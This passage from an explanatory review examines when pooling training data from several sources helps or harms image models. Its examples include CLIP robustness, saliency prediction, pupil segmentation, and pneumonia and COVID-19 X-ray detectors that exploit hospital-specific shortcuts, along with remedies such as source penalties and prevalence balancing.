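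To separate robustness from general accuracy, Nguyen and colleagues trained models on each source with different amounts of data and training time. They then plotted each model's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs against its accuracy on other kinds of images, such as sketches. After a standard rescaling, models from the same source fell close to a straight line. Training longer or on more data moved a model along its line, but changing the source could move it to a different line. One source produces more robust models than another if its models are more accurate on sketches at the same accuracy on ordinary photographs.

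No source was the most robust on every test. Shutterstock was best for sketches and Reddit for objects in unusual positions. Mixing sources did not combine these strengths. A model trained on 7.5 million pictures from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION fell between the lines for 15 million from either source alone. Using all 30 million pictures from both gave nearly the same line as the smaller mix. When Nguyen and colleagues changed the proportions, the line moved smoothly from one source's to the other's. A mix with 2.7 million pictures from each of the six sources was less robust on each test than the best single source for that test.

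They explain this with a linear model. Suppose each dataset has a direction θ in the space of features that best separates its classes. Let θ₁ be the direction for ordinary photographs and θ₂ the direction for sketches. A model trained on a source with direction θ then has a line whose slope is proportional to

⟨θ₂, θ⟩ / ⟨θ₁, θ⟩

where the brackets measure how far two directions agree. Mixing two sources replaces θ with a weighted average of their directions, so it averages the top and bottom of this fraction separately. If one source gives 5/10 and the other 8/10, an equal mix gives 6.5/10. The slope for a mix always falls between the slopes for its sources.

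In this theory, perfect robustness is a slope of 1. If both sources have slopes below 1, the mix cannot be more robust than the better one. But if one source has a slope of 0.8 and the other 1.2, because their shortcuts point in opposite directions, the mix can be closer to 1 than either. Mixing then cancels a shortcut, as it did in the photographers' example, where the pool did better than either source on new pictures.

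The best single source is also a demanding baseline. A developer who knows that users will submit sketches can choose Shutterstock. One who doesn't know what users will submit can't pick the best source in advance, but a mix at least avoids the worst choice. A lower slope also doesn't mean lower accuracy if the added pictures move the model far enough along its line. Nguyen and colleagues recommend evaluating each source separately and taking more from the better ones. They also found a way to predict the effect of a mix with little compute. Averaging the outputs of models trained on separate sources gives almost the same line as training one model on the merged data.

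Later work on CLIP found more benefit from variety. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) varies the visual styles in the training data, which differ more clearly than two websites do. Models trained on many styles recognised clip art and sketches much better than models trained only on natural images, even when the tested style was missing from training. But the number of sources is a poor guide to how useful a mix will be, because adding some styles helped a lot, while adding others helped only a little or made performance slightly worse.

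### Predicting where people look

In some tasks, the datasets differ in what counts as the right answer as well as in which pictures they include. A saliency model, for example, learns from recordings of volunteers' eye movements to predict where people will look in a picture. Kümmerer, Khanuja and Bethge (2025) compared five such datasets in *Modeling Saliency Dataset Bias*. They measured information gain, which is how much better a model predicts each point of gaze than a baseline that ignores the picture and uses only where people tend to look in that dataset. Information gain is measured in bits, and higher is better.

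Kümmerer and colleagues trained a model on all five datasets, with a few settings specific to each, and it gained 1.034 bits on average. A model trained on one dataset and tested on another fell short of that gain by more than 40%. When they trained a model on four datasets and tested it on the fifth, without dataset-specific settings, it gained 0.772 bits. Pooling therefore helped on an unseen dataset, but 58% of the gap remained.

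Most of the rest came from fewer than 20 numbers. Their model has 26,460 parameters that it shares across datasets and that turn features of a picture into a map of likely gaze. The few parameters specific to each dataset control:

- how much weight to give to details of different sizes, measured both relative to the picture and as they appeared to the viewer;
- how strongly people prefer the centre of the picture;
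- how much more attention a striking object gets than a dull one;
- how widely gaze scatters around an object.

When Kümmerer and colleagues kept the shared parameters fixed and fitted only the few dataset-specific ones to the fifth dataset, the gain rose to 0.972 bits, which closed 76% of the remaining gap. Five to ten pictures from the new dataset were enough to improve the result, and about 50 gave nearly the full benefit. Of these parameters, the preference for the centre and the weights for details of different sizes made the most difference.

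Adjusting so few numbers could not have fixed the pooled model if it had failed to learn what attracts attention. The problem was mostly that the laboratories had measured different things. They showed pictures at different sizes and for different lengths of time, so volunteers could look at the same picture in different ways. This is a form of concept shift, and a pooled model without settings for each dataset can only learn a compromise. Those settings also have to suit the particular dataset. When Kümmerer and colleagues gave the fifth dataset the average settings of the other four, the model gained only 0.746 bits, slightly less than the plain pooled model.

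They found an extreme case in SALICON, whose online volunteers moved a mouse over each picture instead of having their eyes tracked. With average settings, a model trained on the five eye-tracking datasets scored −0.03 bits on SALICON, slightly worse than a model that ignores the picture. Adjusting the settings raised the score to 0.26, close to the 0.31 of a model trained on SALICON itself.

Pooling without special settings also did worse than training a separate model for each dataset, even when all five were in the pool, though the drop in performance was smaller than on an unseen dataset. Kümmerer and colleagues suspect that the pooled model was detecting which dataset each picture came from, for example from borders around the pictures, and adjusting its predictions to that dataset.

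### Rescuing very narrow datasets

Pooling can help more when a dataset is too small and uniform to represent even its own setting. In *EllSeg-Gen, towards Domain Generalization for head-mounted eyetracking*, Kothari, Bailey and colleagues (2022) trained networks to find the pupil in close-up images of the eye. They used nine datasets, four of them computer-generated, and always tested on people who were not in the training images. One dataset, Swirski, had only 298 training images, all of one person.

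The table gives the average error in pixels for the five real datasets, on images 320 pixels wide. The column for an average other dataset shows the mean error of seven networks, each trained on a single different dataset.

| Test set | Its own data | All nine pooled | Average other dataset | Best other dataset | Other eight pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swirski | 1.84 | 0.46 | 1.96 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
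| BAT | 0.89 | 0.69 | 1.89 | 1.23 | 1.54 |
| OpenEDS | 0.68 | 0.67 | 1.73 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| LPW | 1.05 | 1.09 | 6.69 | 2.02 | 1.55 |
| Fuhl | 1.72 | 1.84 | 43.4 | 2.99 | 2.63 |

Adding the other eight datasets cut the error on Swirski to a quarter of what it had been. Swirski's own data was so narrow that even training on a pool without Swirski images gave better results on the second person. The error on BAT, which had training images of three people, also fell. The error changed little on the other three datasets, which had many more people.

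The last three columns show results with each dataset as an unseen source. The pool always beat the average single dataset, often by a wide margin. It beat the best single dataset only on LPW and Fuhl, which contain varied lighting and many camera positions. On the other three, where volunteers sat in controlled conditions, one well-matched dataset did better than the pool. A developer without labelled images from the new setting would have to guess which dataset to use.

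These results don't show how much of the benefit came from variety and how much from quantity, since the full pool had about 210,000 training images. Artificial variety could also provide some of the benefit of pooling. When Kothari and colleagues blurred, rotated, shifted and otherwise altered the training images, training on BAT's own data worked as well as training on the pool, although pooling still improved results on Swirski.

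How much pooling helps also depends on how the network rescales its internal signals. Kothari and colleagues rescaled them separately for each image because this improved results on unseen datasets. They also tested the more common method, batch normalisation, which uses averages collected during training. With that method, the error on Swirski was 0.62 pixels after training on Swirski alone and 0.73 after training on the full pool. Pools that included Swirski but left out one other dataset gave errors from 0.27 to 0.70, and most of them beat Swirski alone. For BAT, the error was 0.49 with its own data and 0.93 with the full pool. The case for pooling is therefore strongest for the dataset with a single person, and even there much of the fourfold improvement came from how badly one kind of network did on 298 images.

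## Pneumonia detection trained on two hospitals

In the worked model, merging two collections with different shares of cows created a new shortcut. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) reports the same effect in chest X-rays from real hospitals.

The researchers gathered 158,323 X-rays from three American hospital systems: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital and 3,807 from Indiana University's network. They trained the same type of neural network on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images or on both, and used the Indiana images only for testing. They also set aside about a fifth of the NIH and Mount Sinai images for testing, and no patient had images in both the training and test sets.

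Pneumonia prevalence was 1.2% at NIH, 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.0% at Indiana. Most of the Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all of Indiana's patients were outpatients. Software labeled Mount Sinai's images from radiologists' reports and counted a case as positive even when the report mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. NIH and Indiana had stricter labels, so part of the gap in prevalence is probably concept shift.

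The table gives the AUC for each combination of training and test data.

| Training data | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai merged | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

### What the merged score measures

Within each hospital, the pooled model ranked patients about as well as the model trained only there. It scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai, compared with 0.802 for the single-hospital model, and 0.733 at NIH, compared with 0.750. The pooled model's overall score of 0.931 therefore overstates how much it improved on the single-hospital models.

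Most of the extra AUC comes from comparing patients in different hospitals. The merged test set has 8,388 images from Mount Sinai and 22,062 from NIH. At the overall prevalence of each hospital, about 91.5% of the images with pneumonia come from Mount Sinai, but only 20.2% of the images without it do. By the formula from the worked model, ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without looking at the lungs, gives an AUC of

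(1 + 0.915 − 0.202) / 2 ≈ 0.86

Zech and colleagues applied the same ranking to the actual test images and got a score of 0.861. A model that uses only the hospital therefore scores much higher than any model did within a single hospital.

The pooled model's score fits this explanation closely. The accuracy figures that Zech and colleagues report imply that pneumonia was slightly more common in Mount Sinai's test images than in its images overall, at about 35.8%. In that case, 73.7% of the pairs behind the merged AUC match a Mount Sinai image with pneumonia against an NIH image without it. Another 18.2% are pairs within Mount Sinai, and 6.5% are pairs within NIH. Suppose a model ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, and ordered the images within each hospital as well as the pooled model did. Its AUC would be

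0.737 + 0.182 × 0.805 + 0.065 × 0.733 ≈ 0.931

The match shows that a model can reach 0.931 without diagnosing pneumonia any better than the single-hospital models. It doesn't prove that the network used this ranking, since other rankings could produce the same total.

The merged score would also mislead a hospital that wanted to use the model for screening. For each test set, Zech and colleagues chose a cut-off that detected about 95% of pneumonia cases. The pooled model then correctly cleared 71% of the patients without pneumonia in the merged set, but only 45% at Mount Sinai and 23% at NIH. The merged figure can exceed both because so few of the cases come from NIH that a single cut-off can detect 95% of all cases while missing up to three-fifths of those at NIH. At Indiana, the model cleared 23% of patients without pneumonia, and only 1.3% of the patients it flagged had the disease, barely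 more than the 1.0% among all patients there.

### The result at Indiana

Results from Indiana, the unseen hospital, provide some evidence in favour of pooling. Whatever the pooled model had learned about the two training hospitals, it ranked Indiana's patients better than either single-hospital model did. Its AUC there was 0.815, compared with 0.756 for the Mount Sinai model and 0.725 for the NIH model.

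However, only 39 of Indiana's images showed pneumonia. Moving one of them from the bottom of the ranking to the top raises the AUC by 1/39, or about 0.026. Three such moves would raise it by more than the pooled model's lead over the Mount Sinai model.

The 95% confidence intervals overlap a lot: 0.745 to 0.885 for the pooled model, 0.674 to 0.838 for the Mount Sinai model and 0.644 to 0.807 for the NIH model. If the errors in these scores were independent, the interval for the pooled model's lead would be roughly −0.05 to 0.17 over the Mount Sinai model and −0.02 to 0.20 over the NIH model. The models ranked the same images, so the errors are probably correlated, and a paired test could give narrower intervals, but Zech and colleagues don't report one. Pooling more likely than not helped at Indiana, but the results are too imprecise to be sure.

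These results also can't show whether variety was responsible, because the pooled model had more training images. It had about 108,000, compared with 78,000 for the NIH model and 30,000 for the Mount Sinai model.

The small number of cases also limits the evidence that single-hospital models transfer well. Zech and colleagues found no significant difference between either model's score at its own hospital and its score at Indiana. But with 39 cases, a test can easily miss a real drop of several points.

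### How the network could recognise a hospital

Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to recognise where an X-ray came from. It was right for 99.95% of the NIH test images, 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai and 95.6% of those from Indiana.

One clue to an image's source was the laterality marker, a small metal token that technicians place at the edge of the image to show the patient's left or right side. Hospitals use different tokens and place them differently. But removing the tokens would not have hidden the source. Zech and colleagues divided each image into 49 regions and measured how strongly each region indicated the correct hospital. In a sample of NIH images, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty. They suggest that differences in how hospitals take, process and compress images leave traces across the whole picture.

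The same problem can occur within one hospital. Another network identified whether Mount Sinai's portable X-rays came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department, with no errors on 6,254 test images. The wards used Konica Minolta scanners and the emergency department used Fujifilm. The hospital's archive also stored the emergency images with inverted colours, so air appeared white. Zech and colleagues noticed the inversion only when they looked through the images by hand. Pneumonia prevalence was 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department, so a network trained only at Mount Sinai could also have used differences between the scanners as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia.

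### Changing only the prevalence

A network can recognise the hospital, but the pneumonia model may not have done so, or doing so may not have harmed its performance elsewhere. NIH and Mount Sinai also differ in their patients, scanners and labels. Zech and colleagues therefore built five training pools from the same two hospitals. Each pool had 10,000 patients from each hospital, an overall pneumonia prevalence of 5%, and equal prevalence among men and women. The pools were designed to differ only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

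The last column of the table applies the formula for ranking by hospital alone.

| Prevalence at Mount Sinai | Prevalence at NIH | AUC in the pool | AUC at Indiana | AUC from hospital alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 | 0.76 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 | 0.71 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 | 0.71 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 | 0.76 |

When pneumonia was equally prevalent at both hospitals, the model did about as well at Indiana as in the pool. It could still have recognised the hospital, but this would not have helped it predict pneumonia. As the prevalence became more unequal, the in-pool score rose and the score at Indiana fell. This happened whichever hospital had the higher prevalence, so the cause can't be something peculiar to sick patients at Mount Sinai. The scanners, markers and labelling methods were the same in all five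 pools, so they can explain the pattern only if unequal prevalence made them useful for predicting pneumonia.

The rise in scores within the pool is better established than the fall at Indiana. An earlier version of the study, *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018), lists in-pool test sets of 3,838 to 3,960 images, each with nearly 200 pneumonia cases at 5% prevalence, while Indiana had only 39 cases. The interval for the lowest Indiana score (0.552 to 0.730) overlaps the one for the balanced model there (0.645 to 0.819). For all four unequal pools, Zech and colleagues found that the in-pool score was significantly higher than the Indiana score. All four also did worse at Indiana than the balanced pool, but Zech and colleagues did not test whether the five Indiana scores differed from one another.

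The worked model does not predict a drop at Indiana, because in that model knowing the source left the ranking within each collection unchanged. Indiana's X-rays probably varied in how much they resembled Mount Sinai's. If the network gave higher scores to those with a closer resemblance, it would have changed the ranking of patients for reasons unrelated to their lungs.

The experiment also changes how varied the pneumonia cases are. In the two most unequal pools, 990 of every 1,000 cases come from one hospital, so the network has little chance to learn what pneumonia looks like in images from the other. This may explain part of the fall at Indiana, but it can't explain the rise in the pool.

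Discarding images to equalise prevalence may not always help. The original pool, with prevalences of 34.2% and 1.2%, scored 0.815 at Indiana, while the balanced pool scored 0.732. The intervals overlap here too, but the original pool had nearly eight times as many training images and around sixteen times as many with pneumonia. The extra data may have helped more than removing the shortcut.

### COVID-19 detectors with a separate source for each label

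In 2020, many researchers built COVID-19 detectors by combining new X-rays of infected patients with older collections of other chest X-rays. Every image in one source was positive and every image in another was negative, which is the largest possible difference in prevalence, so ranking images by source alone would give an AUC of 1. Some of the negative images came from children aged one to five, while the COVID-19 patients were over 40 on average, so a model could also succeed by telling children from adults.

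In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues tried to remove the obvious shortcuts. They used high-quality images of 655 COVID-19 patients from Spain, Germany and the United States, and 1,069 images of other pneumonia from before the pandemic. They cropped each image to the area around the lungs, which removed most of the text and markers near the edges.

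Ben Ahmed and colleagues first merged all the sources and tested on images from that pool. An earlier version of the paper, *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* (2021), gives the AUC as 0.997. They found this suspicious because expert radiologists struggle to diagnose COVID-19 from X-rays alone. They then trained models on one source per label and tested them on new images from those sources and on images from other sources.

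| Source of COVID-19 images | Source of other pneumonia images | AUC on seen sources | AUC on unseen sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hannover, Germany | NIH, United States | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Valencia, Spain | Valencia, Spain | 0.96 | 0.63 |

An AUC of 0.38 is worse than chance, so the first model tended to give COVID-19 patients lower scores than patients with other kinds of pneumonia. This can happen if the traces that marked COVID-19 images in training are more common among the negative images in the unseen test. The perfect score on seen sources came from 30 images, while the unseen test had more than 900.

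The Valencia images came from one regional health system, and the same team had prepared both collections. With fewer differences between the positive and negative images, the model did slightly worse on sources seen in training and much better on unseen ones. Ben Ahmed and colleagues think it may have learned some real signs of COVID-19, though they attribute most of its performance on the seen sources to shortcuts. They had too few sources to identify which differences were responsible.

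Ben Ahmed and colleagues also tried adapting a model to new sources by training it further on 80 COVID-19 images from Spain and 80 images of other pneumonia from CheXpert, an American collection. Accuracy on new images rose from 51% to 98% for the Spanish source and from 12% to 94% for CheXpert. They suggest that the extra training taught the model to ignore features specific to each source. But each new source again had only one label, so the model could have reached the same accuracy by learning to recognise the two sources. Maps of the image areas that influenced its decisions were inconclusive.

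DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, tried to identify the shortcuts. They built hundreds of models based on designs from dozens of published studies. According to the Allen School (2021), their department at the University of Washington, accuracy fell by half on images from outside hospitals. This is a looser measure than the AUCs above, so we can't tell whether their models failed more badly than Ben Ahmed's.

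Their other tests give better evidence of what the models had learned. Maps of the areas that influenced the models' predictions sometimes highlighted the lungs, but sometimes highlighted text, arrows or the corners of the image, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. DeGrave and colleagues then paired positive X-rays with negative ones and swapped the written text between them. This changed the models' predictions even though the lungs stayed the same. Changing the data had a large effect on performance, but changing the network's design had little effect.

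### Penalising features that reveal the source

One possible remedy for a model that relies on source signal is to penalise it for keeping that signal. Trivedi, Robinson and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning models for COVID-19 chest x-ray classification*, tried this on COVIDx, a merged collection with 421 images of COVID-19, 6,040 of other pneumonia and 8,851 of patients without pneumonia. All the COVID-19 images came from four small sources, and all but 28 of the other images came from a fifth.

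Their method starts with a fixed network that turns each X-ray into a list of numbers. A small trainable network compresses this list, and two classifiers use the result. One predicts the diagnosis and the other predicts the source. Training adjusts the compression to minimise

diagnosis loss − λ × source loss

so it favours features that help the first classifier and hinder the second. The source classifier meanwhile keeps learning to do its own job as well as it can. The weight λ starts at 10 and falls towards 1, which makes hiding the source most important early in training.

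Trivedi and colleagues used 31,530 X-rays from a group of Chinese hospitals as the unseen source. They compared the penalty with the simpler approach of removing everything outside the lungs and evening out the contrast. The table shows the results for one choice of fixed network, which other researchers had already trained on chest X-rays. Each diagnosis score is the average AUC across the three diagnoses.

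| Method | Diagnosis, in-pool AUC | Diagnosis, unseen AUC | Identifying the source, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.94 |
| Lungs only, even contrast | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Source penalty | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Both | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.53 |

The penalty improved diagnosis at the unseen hospitals and reduced the in-pool score, as expected if it removed a shortcut. It also helped with two other fixed networks, but the best AUC at the unseen hospitals with any of them was 0.73. Removing the area outside the lungs left much of the source signal, which agrees with Zech and colleagues' finding that most regions of an X-ray can be used to identify its hospital.

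The source classifier's low score probably overstates how much signal the penalty removed. An average AUC of 0.90 over three diagnoses means the AUC for COVID-19 was at least 0.70, because the other two cannot exceed 1. Nearly all the images without COVID-19 came from one source, so a model can identify that source about as well as it can detect COVID-19. The source classifier's AUC of 0.56 therefore suggests that it missed information that was still there.

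The same overlap limits any such penalty. If every positive image comes from one source and every negative image from another, removing information about the source also removes information about the disease. In the Allen School article, Janizek similarly says that techniques for reducing shortcuts fail when a patient's COVID-19 status coincides perfectly with the source. DeGrave and colleagues recommend that every participating hospital supply both positive and negative images.

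Merged collections can avoid at least some of these shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a search for differences in sharpness and contrast that could reveal the label. The search found both in COVIDx but neither in three collections that medical professionals assembled, two of which combine images from several institutions.

Images from different scanners can still look different when their labels are balanced. In *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers*, Menéndez Fernández-Miranda, Marqués Fraguela and colleagues (2024) used images from two Spanish hospitals, balanced so that half the images from each scanner were positive for COVID-19. They trained a model on 300 images from one hospital's Fujifilm scanner. Its AUC fell by 0.098 on images from the same type of scanner at the second hospital, and by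 0.189 on images from a Carestream scanner there. On images from a General Electric scanner, which converts X-ray exposure into brightness differently, it fell by 0.335, to chance level.

The researchers also tried pooling while keeping the total at 300 images. Replacing half the images with Fujifilm images from the second hospital did not significantly change the AUC on the first hospital's images. Taking about a third of the images from each of three scanners, the two hospitals' Fujifilm scanners and the General Electric one, lowered it by 0.080. Some of this loss may reflect having fewer images from the first hospital. The researchers tested the pooled models only on the first hospital's Fujifilm images, so the experiment doesn't show whether adding General Electric images would have fixed the failure on the General Electric scanner.

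## Chest X-ray collections combined in pairs

The pneumonia study covered one disease and one pair of training hospitals. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison across four public chest X-ray collections and nine labels, and judged each model by its worst-group accuracy.

The table shows the size of each collection and the prevalence of three of the labels: pneumonia, cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) and edema (fluid in the lungs).

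| Collection | Origin | Images | Pneumonia | Cardiomegaly | Edema |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Boston | 243,000 | 6.8% | 17.1% | 11.8% |
| CheXpert | Stanford | 192,000 | 2.4% | 12.4% | 26.0% |
| NIH | Maryland | 113,000 | 1.3% | 2.5% | 2.1% |
| PadChest | Spain | 100,000 | 4.8% | 9.2% | 1.2% |

For each of nine labels, Compton and colleagues trained one network on a single collection and another on that collection plus a second one. With four starting collections and three possible additions to each, they ran 108 comparisons, three times each. They tested both networks on new images from the two collections' hospitals, which they split into four groups by hospital and by whether the patient was sick or healthy.

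This design should favour pooling because the pooled network has trained on images from both hospitals in the test, while the single-source network has trained on images from only one.

### How often the second source did harm

Adding the second source lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of the 108 cases (43%). When Compton and colleagues randomly cut the pooled data to the size of the original collection, that share rose to 51%. Some of the benefit of pooling therefore came from having more images.

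If adding a second source made no difference, random variation between training runs would still lower the score about half the time. The counts show that pooling did not reliably improve the score, even in a test that favoured it, but they do not establish that pooling caused harm. Evidence of harm has to come from patterns among the cases where the score fell.

One such pattern suggests that the networks used the hospital as a shortcut. If a disease is more common at hospital A than at hospital B, a network could use the rule that everyone at A is sick and everyone at B is healthy. This rule is right for A's sick patients and B's healthy ones, but wrong for A's healthy patients and B's sick ones. A network that starts to use it should improve on the first two groups and get worse on the other two, whereas learning more about the disease should not make any group worse. In 37 of the 47 harmed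 cases, accuracy rose on the groups that the hospital rule gets right and fell on the groups it gets wrong.

In 44 of the 47 cases where pooling did harm, the worst group was one that the rule misclassifies. The same was true in 92 of all 108 cases, so the networks may also have used the shortcut in many of the cases where pooling helped, with other gains outweighing the damage.

A change in prevalence could explain part of the harm more simply. Each network in effect uses a fixed cut-off to label patients sick or healthy. Adding PadChest to CheXpert lowers the prevalence of edema in the training data from 26% to 17.5%. A network trained on the mix will be less likely to label any patient sick, even if it cannot tell the hospitals apart, so it will miss more sick patients at both. But this would also raise accuracy on healthy patients at both hospitals, and would not naturally produce the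 pattern in the 37 cases, where one hospital's sick patients are grouped with the other's healthy ones.

### Which pairs and diseases did worst

For most diseases, the rarer the disease was in the added source relative to the original collection, the more harm the source did. A linear model that used only the disease and the ratio of the two prevalences predicted the change in worst-group accuracy with a correlation of 0.57, which leaves about two-thirds of the variation unexplained. Adding NIH, where pneumonia and cardiomegaly are rarest, did harm in 16 of 27 cases. Adding PadChest did harm in 12, CheXpert in 10 and MIMIC-CXR in 9.

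Adding a second source almost always improved worst-group accuracy for cardiomegaly, but for pneumonia it seldom helped and often made accuracy much worse. A larger prevalence gap for pneumonia does not explain this. Between MIMIC-CXR and NIH, for example, the odds of pneumonia differ by a factor of 5.5 and the odds of cardiomegaly by a factor of 8, so the hospital is the stronger clue for cardiomegaly.

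Compton and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how hard each disease is to see. Median worst-group accuracy was 0.36 for cardiomegaly and 0.16 for pneumonia. When signs of the disease are faint, knowing the hospital helps prediction relatively more, as knowing the background did in the worked model. They also mention concept shift as a possible cause, since the collections used different software to extract labels from radiologists' reports.

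Those labels are unreliable in any case. Two radiologists who checked a sample from MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert for *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) disagreed with many of the labels. Rafferty and Rajan also trained seven kinds of network on each of the four collections separately, and most did far worse on the collections they weren't trained on. One network trained on PadChest had an average AUC of 0.944 on PadChest, 0.814 on NIH and 0.646 on CheXpert. Differences in labelling and scanners could both contribute to drops like these.

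### Source signal in 64 pixels

Compton and colleagues tested how much of an image a network needs to recognise its source. They cut a square from the centre, enlarged it and trained a network to identify the collection it came from. Accuracy was 99.9% with the full image of 224 by 224 pixels, 90.4% with a square of 32 by 32 pixels and 73.0% with 8 by 8 pixels, compared with 25% for guessing. A network that only had to separate MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert from NIH and PadChest reached 99.6% with 8 by 8 pixels.

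That last result may simply reflect a difference in file format. NIH and PadChest distribute their images as PNG files, while the other two use JPEG, which discards fine detail and can leave compression artifacts.

However, file formats cannot be the whole explanation. Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, converted images from the same four collections to a common format, compression setting and size. They cropped each image to the lungs and blacked out the top corners, where most of the markers are. Their best network still identified the source with about 99% accuracy, and it did almost as well when they blacked out everything except the heart, lungs and nearby vessels.

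Dack and Dai then removed different kinds of information from the images to see which the network relied on. Cutting each image into patches and shuffling them left accuracy at 97.8%, so the network hardly used the overall anatomy. Shuffling every pixel, which preserves only the mix of light and dark, reduced accuracy to 62.5%. The network can therefore learn a lot about the source from brightness alone, and it gets most of the rest from fine texture.

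In the reverse test, the network was given only thin outlines of the organs, with no texture or brightness, and it was still right 88.6% of the time. Some of this signal probably reflects real differences in the patients or how they were positioned. The lungs fill about 33% of the average PadChest image and 26% of the average CheXpert image. Cleaning up the images would not remove such differences, and a diagnosis may depend on some of them.

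### Readable does not mean used

Compton and colleagues next trained a simple linear classifier to identify the hospital from the internal features of each of their disease-detection networks. They used only sick patients or only healthy ones so that the classifier could not infer the hospital from disease. It was almost always right, even for hospitals that the network had never trained on. The same kind of classifier was right about the disease only 70–80% of the time. The hospital signal was spread over many features, which makes it harder to remove.

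Many of these networks had trained on images from a single hospital, so their training did not reward telling hospitals apart. The signal identifying the hospital must have passed through the networks simply because it was in the images.

Rahbar (2026), in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, shows this with brain scans from six sites. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a linear classifier scored 0.95 at identifying the site from the features of a network pretrained on about 41,000 brain scans. It scored 0.96 with the same network before training, when its weights were random, and 0.95 with no network, from raw scans shrunk to 12 points on a side.

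So being able to predict an X-ray's source from a model's features shows that a shortcut is available, but not that the model uses it. The changes in group accuracy are better evidence that it does, because they are based on the model's predictions.

### What balancing achieved

If unequal prevalence creates the shortcut, balancing prevalence should remove it. Compton and colleagues did this by discarding healthy images from the lower-prevalence source until its prevalence matched the other's. This can remove much of a dataset. NIH has about 1,500 images with pneumonia, so matching the prevalence in MIMIC-CXR means keeping only about 20,000 of its roughly 111,000 other images.

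The table divides the 108 cases by the effect of plain pooling. Compton and colleagues report most of these numbers directly, and the 54 and 87 are calculated from their breakdown by added source.

| Effect of plain pooling | Cases | Balancing did worse than plain pooling | Balanced pair beat the single source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowered worst-group accuracy | 47 | 2 | 33 |
| Raised worst-group accuracy | 61 | 26 | 54 |
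| All | 108 | 28 | 87 |

Balancing improved on plain pooling in 45 of the 47 cases where plain pooling had done harm, but the single source was still better in 12 of those 45. Balancing made the result worse in 26 of the 61 cases where plain pooling had helped. It still looks clearly better as a default, since it beat the single source in 87 cases, while plain pooling did so in 61. Balancing helped most when the two collections' prevalences were far apart.

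Part of its success may come from a higher overall share of sick patients rather than from any effect on the shortcut. Discarding only healthy images raises that share from 5.1% to 6.8% in the MIMIC-CXR and NIH example. A network trained on this mix will classify more people as sick, which helps the group that usually does worst. Moving the cut-off of a network trained on all the images might achieve some of the same improvement without discarding data.

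The lost data probably explains many of the failures. When Compton and colleagues gave the balanced and unbalanced pools the same number of images, balancing did harm in 16% of cases, down from about a quarter.

Balancing can also fail in a way that more data would not fix. Suppose disease makes the lungs look one shade brighter, and hospital A's scanner makes every picture one shade brighter than hospital B's. Half the patients at each hospital are sick, so hospital and disease are uncorrelated. But a healthy patient's lungs at A look as bright as a sick patient's at B. Among pictures of that shade, everyone from A is healthy and everyone from B is sick, so any clue to the hospital also helps with the diagnosis. If the clue is right 90% of the time, a network that follows it misdiagnoses a tenth of these patients. If it is always right, the network can correct for the scanner and make no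 mistakes.

Compton and colleagues cite earlier theory, by three of them and another colleague, that balancing removes the overall link between source and label, but the two can remain linked among similar inputs unless the input fully reveals its source. A strong source signal is therefore dangerous when label prevalence differs between sources, but can help after balancing. Balancing failed most often for atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), and the features of the atelectasis networks revealed the hospital least well, with 93% accuracy compared with 99%. This fits the theory, but is weak support because it involves only one label.

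Compton and colleagues balanced their data only by discarding images. Giving rare examples extra weight would keep all the data, although Puli and colleagues' analysis of margins suggests that this may leave a shortcut in place. Compton and colleagues also chose when to stop training by a score that does not account for hospital, and the pooled networks might have looked better if training had stopped when worst-group accuracy peaked. They never combined more than two sources, and they tested only on hospitals in the pool or about to join it, so their results provide little evidence about whether a pooled network would do better at a fifth hospital.

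### Large pretrained models for X-rays

Compton and colleagues used a fairly small network first trained on everyday photographs. Developers now often start from a foundation model, a large network pretrained on many medical images and then adapted to a particular task. Its training data may come from dozens of hospitals, so if variety alone removed source signal, the effect should appear in these models.

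*Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) measures how similarly pretrained models represent the same chest X-ray, using 153 pairs of models and 2,500 images. An image's source dataset accounts for 48% of the variation in agreement between models, and the 14 medical findings account for 10%. Much of this overlaps with other differences between datasets, such as the angle of the X-ray. After allowing for the other variables, the source still accounts for 14% and the findings for less than 1%. This evidence is indirect, since two models could agree about an image without either using its source to make a diagnosis.

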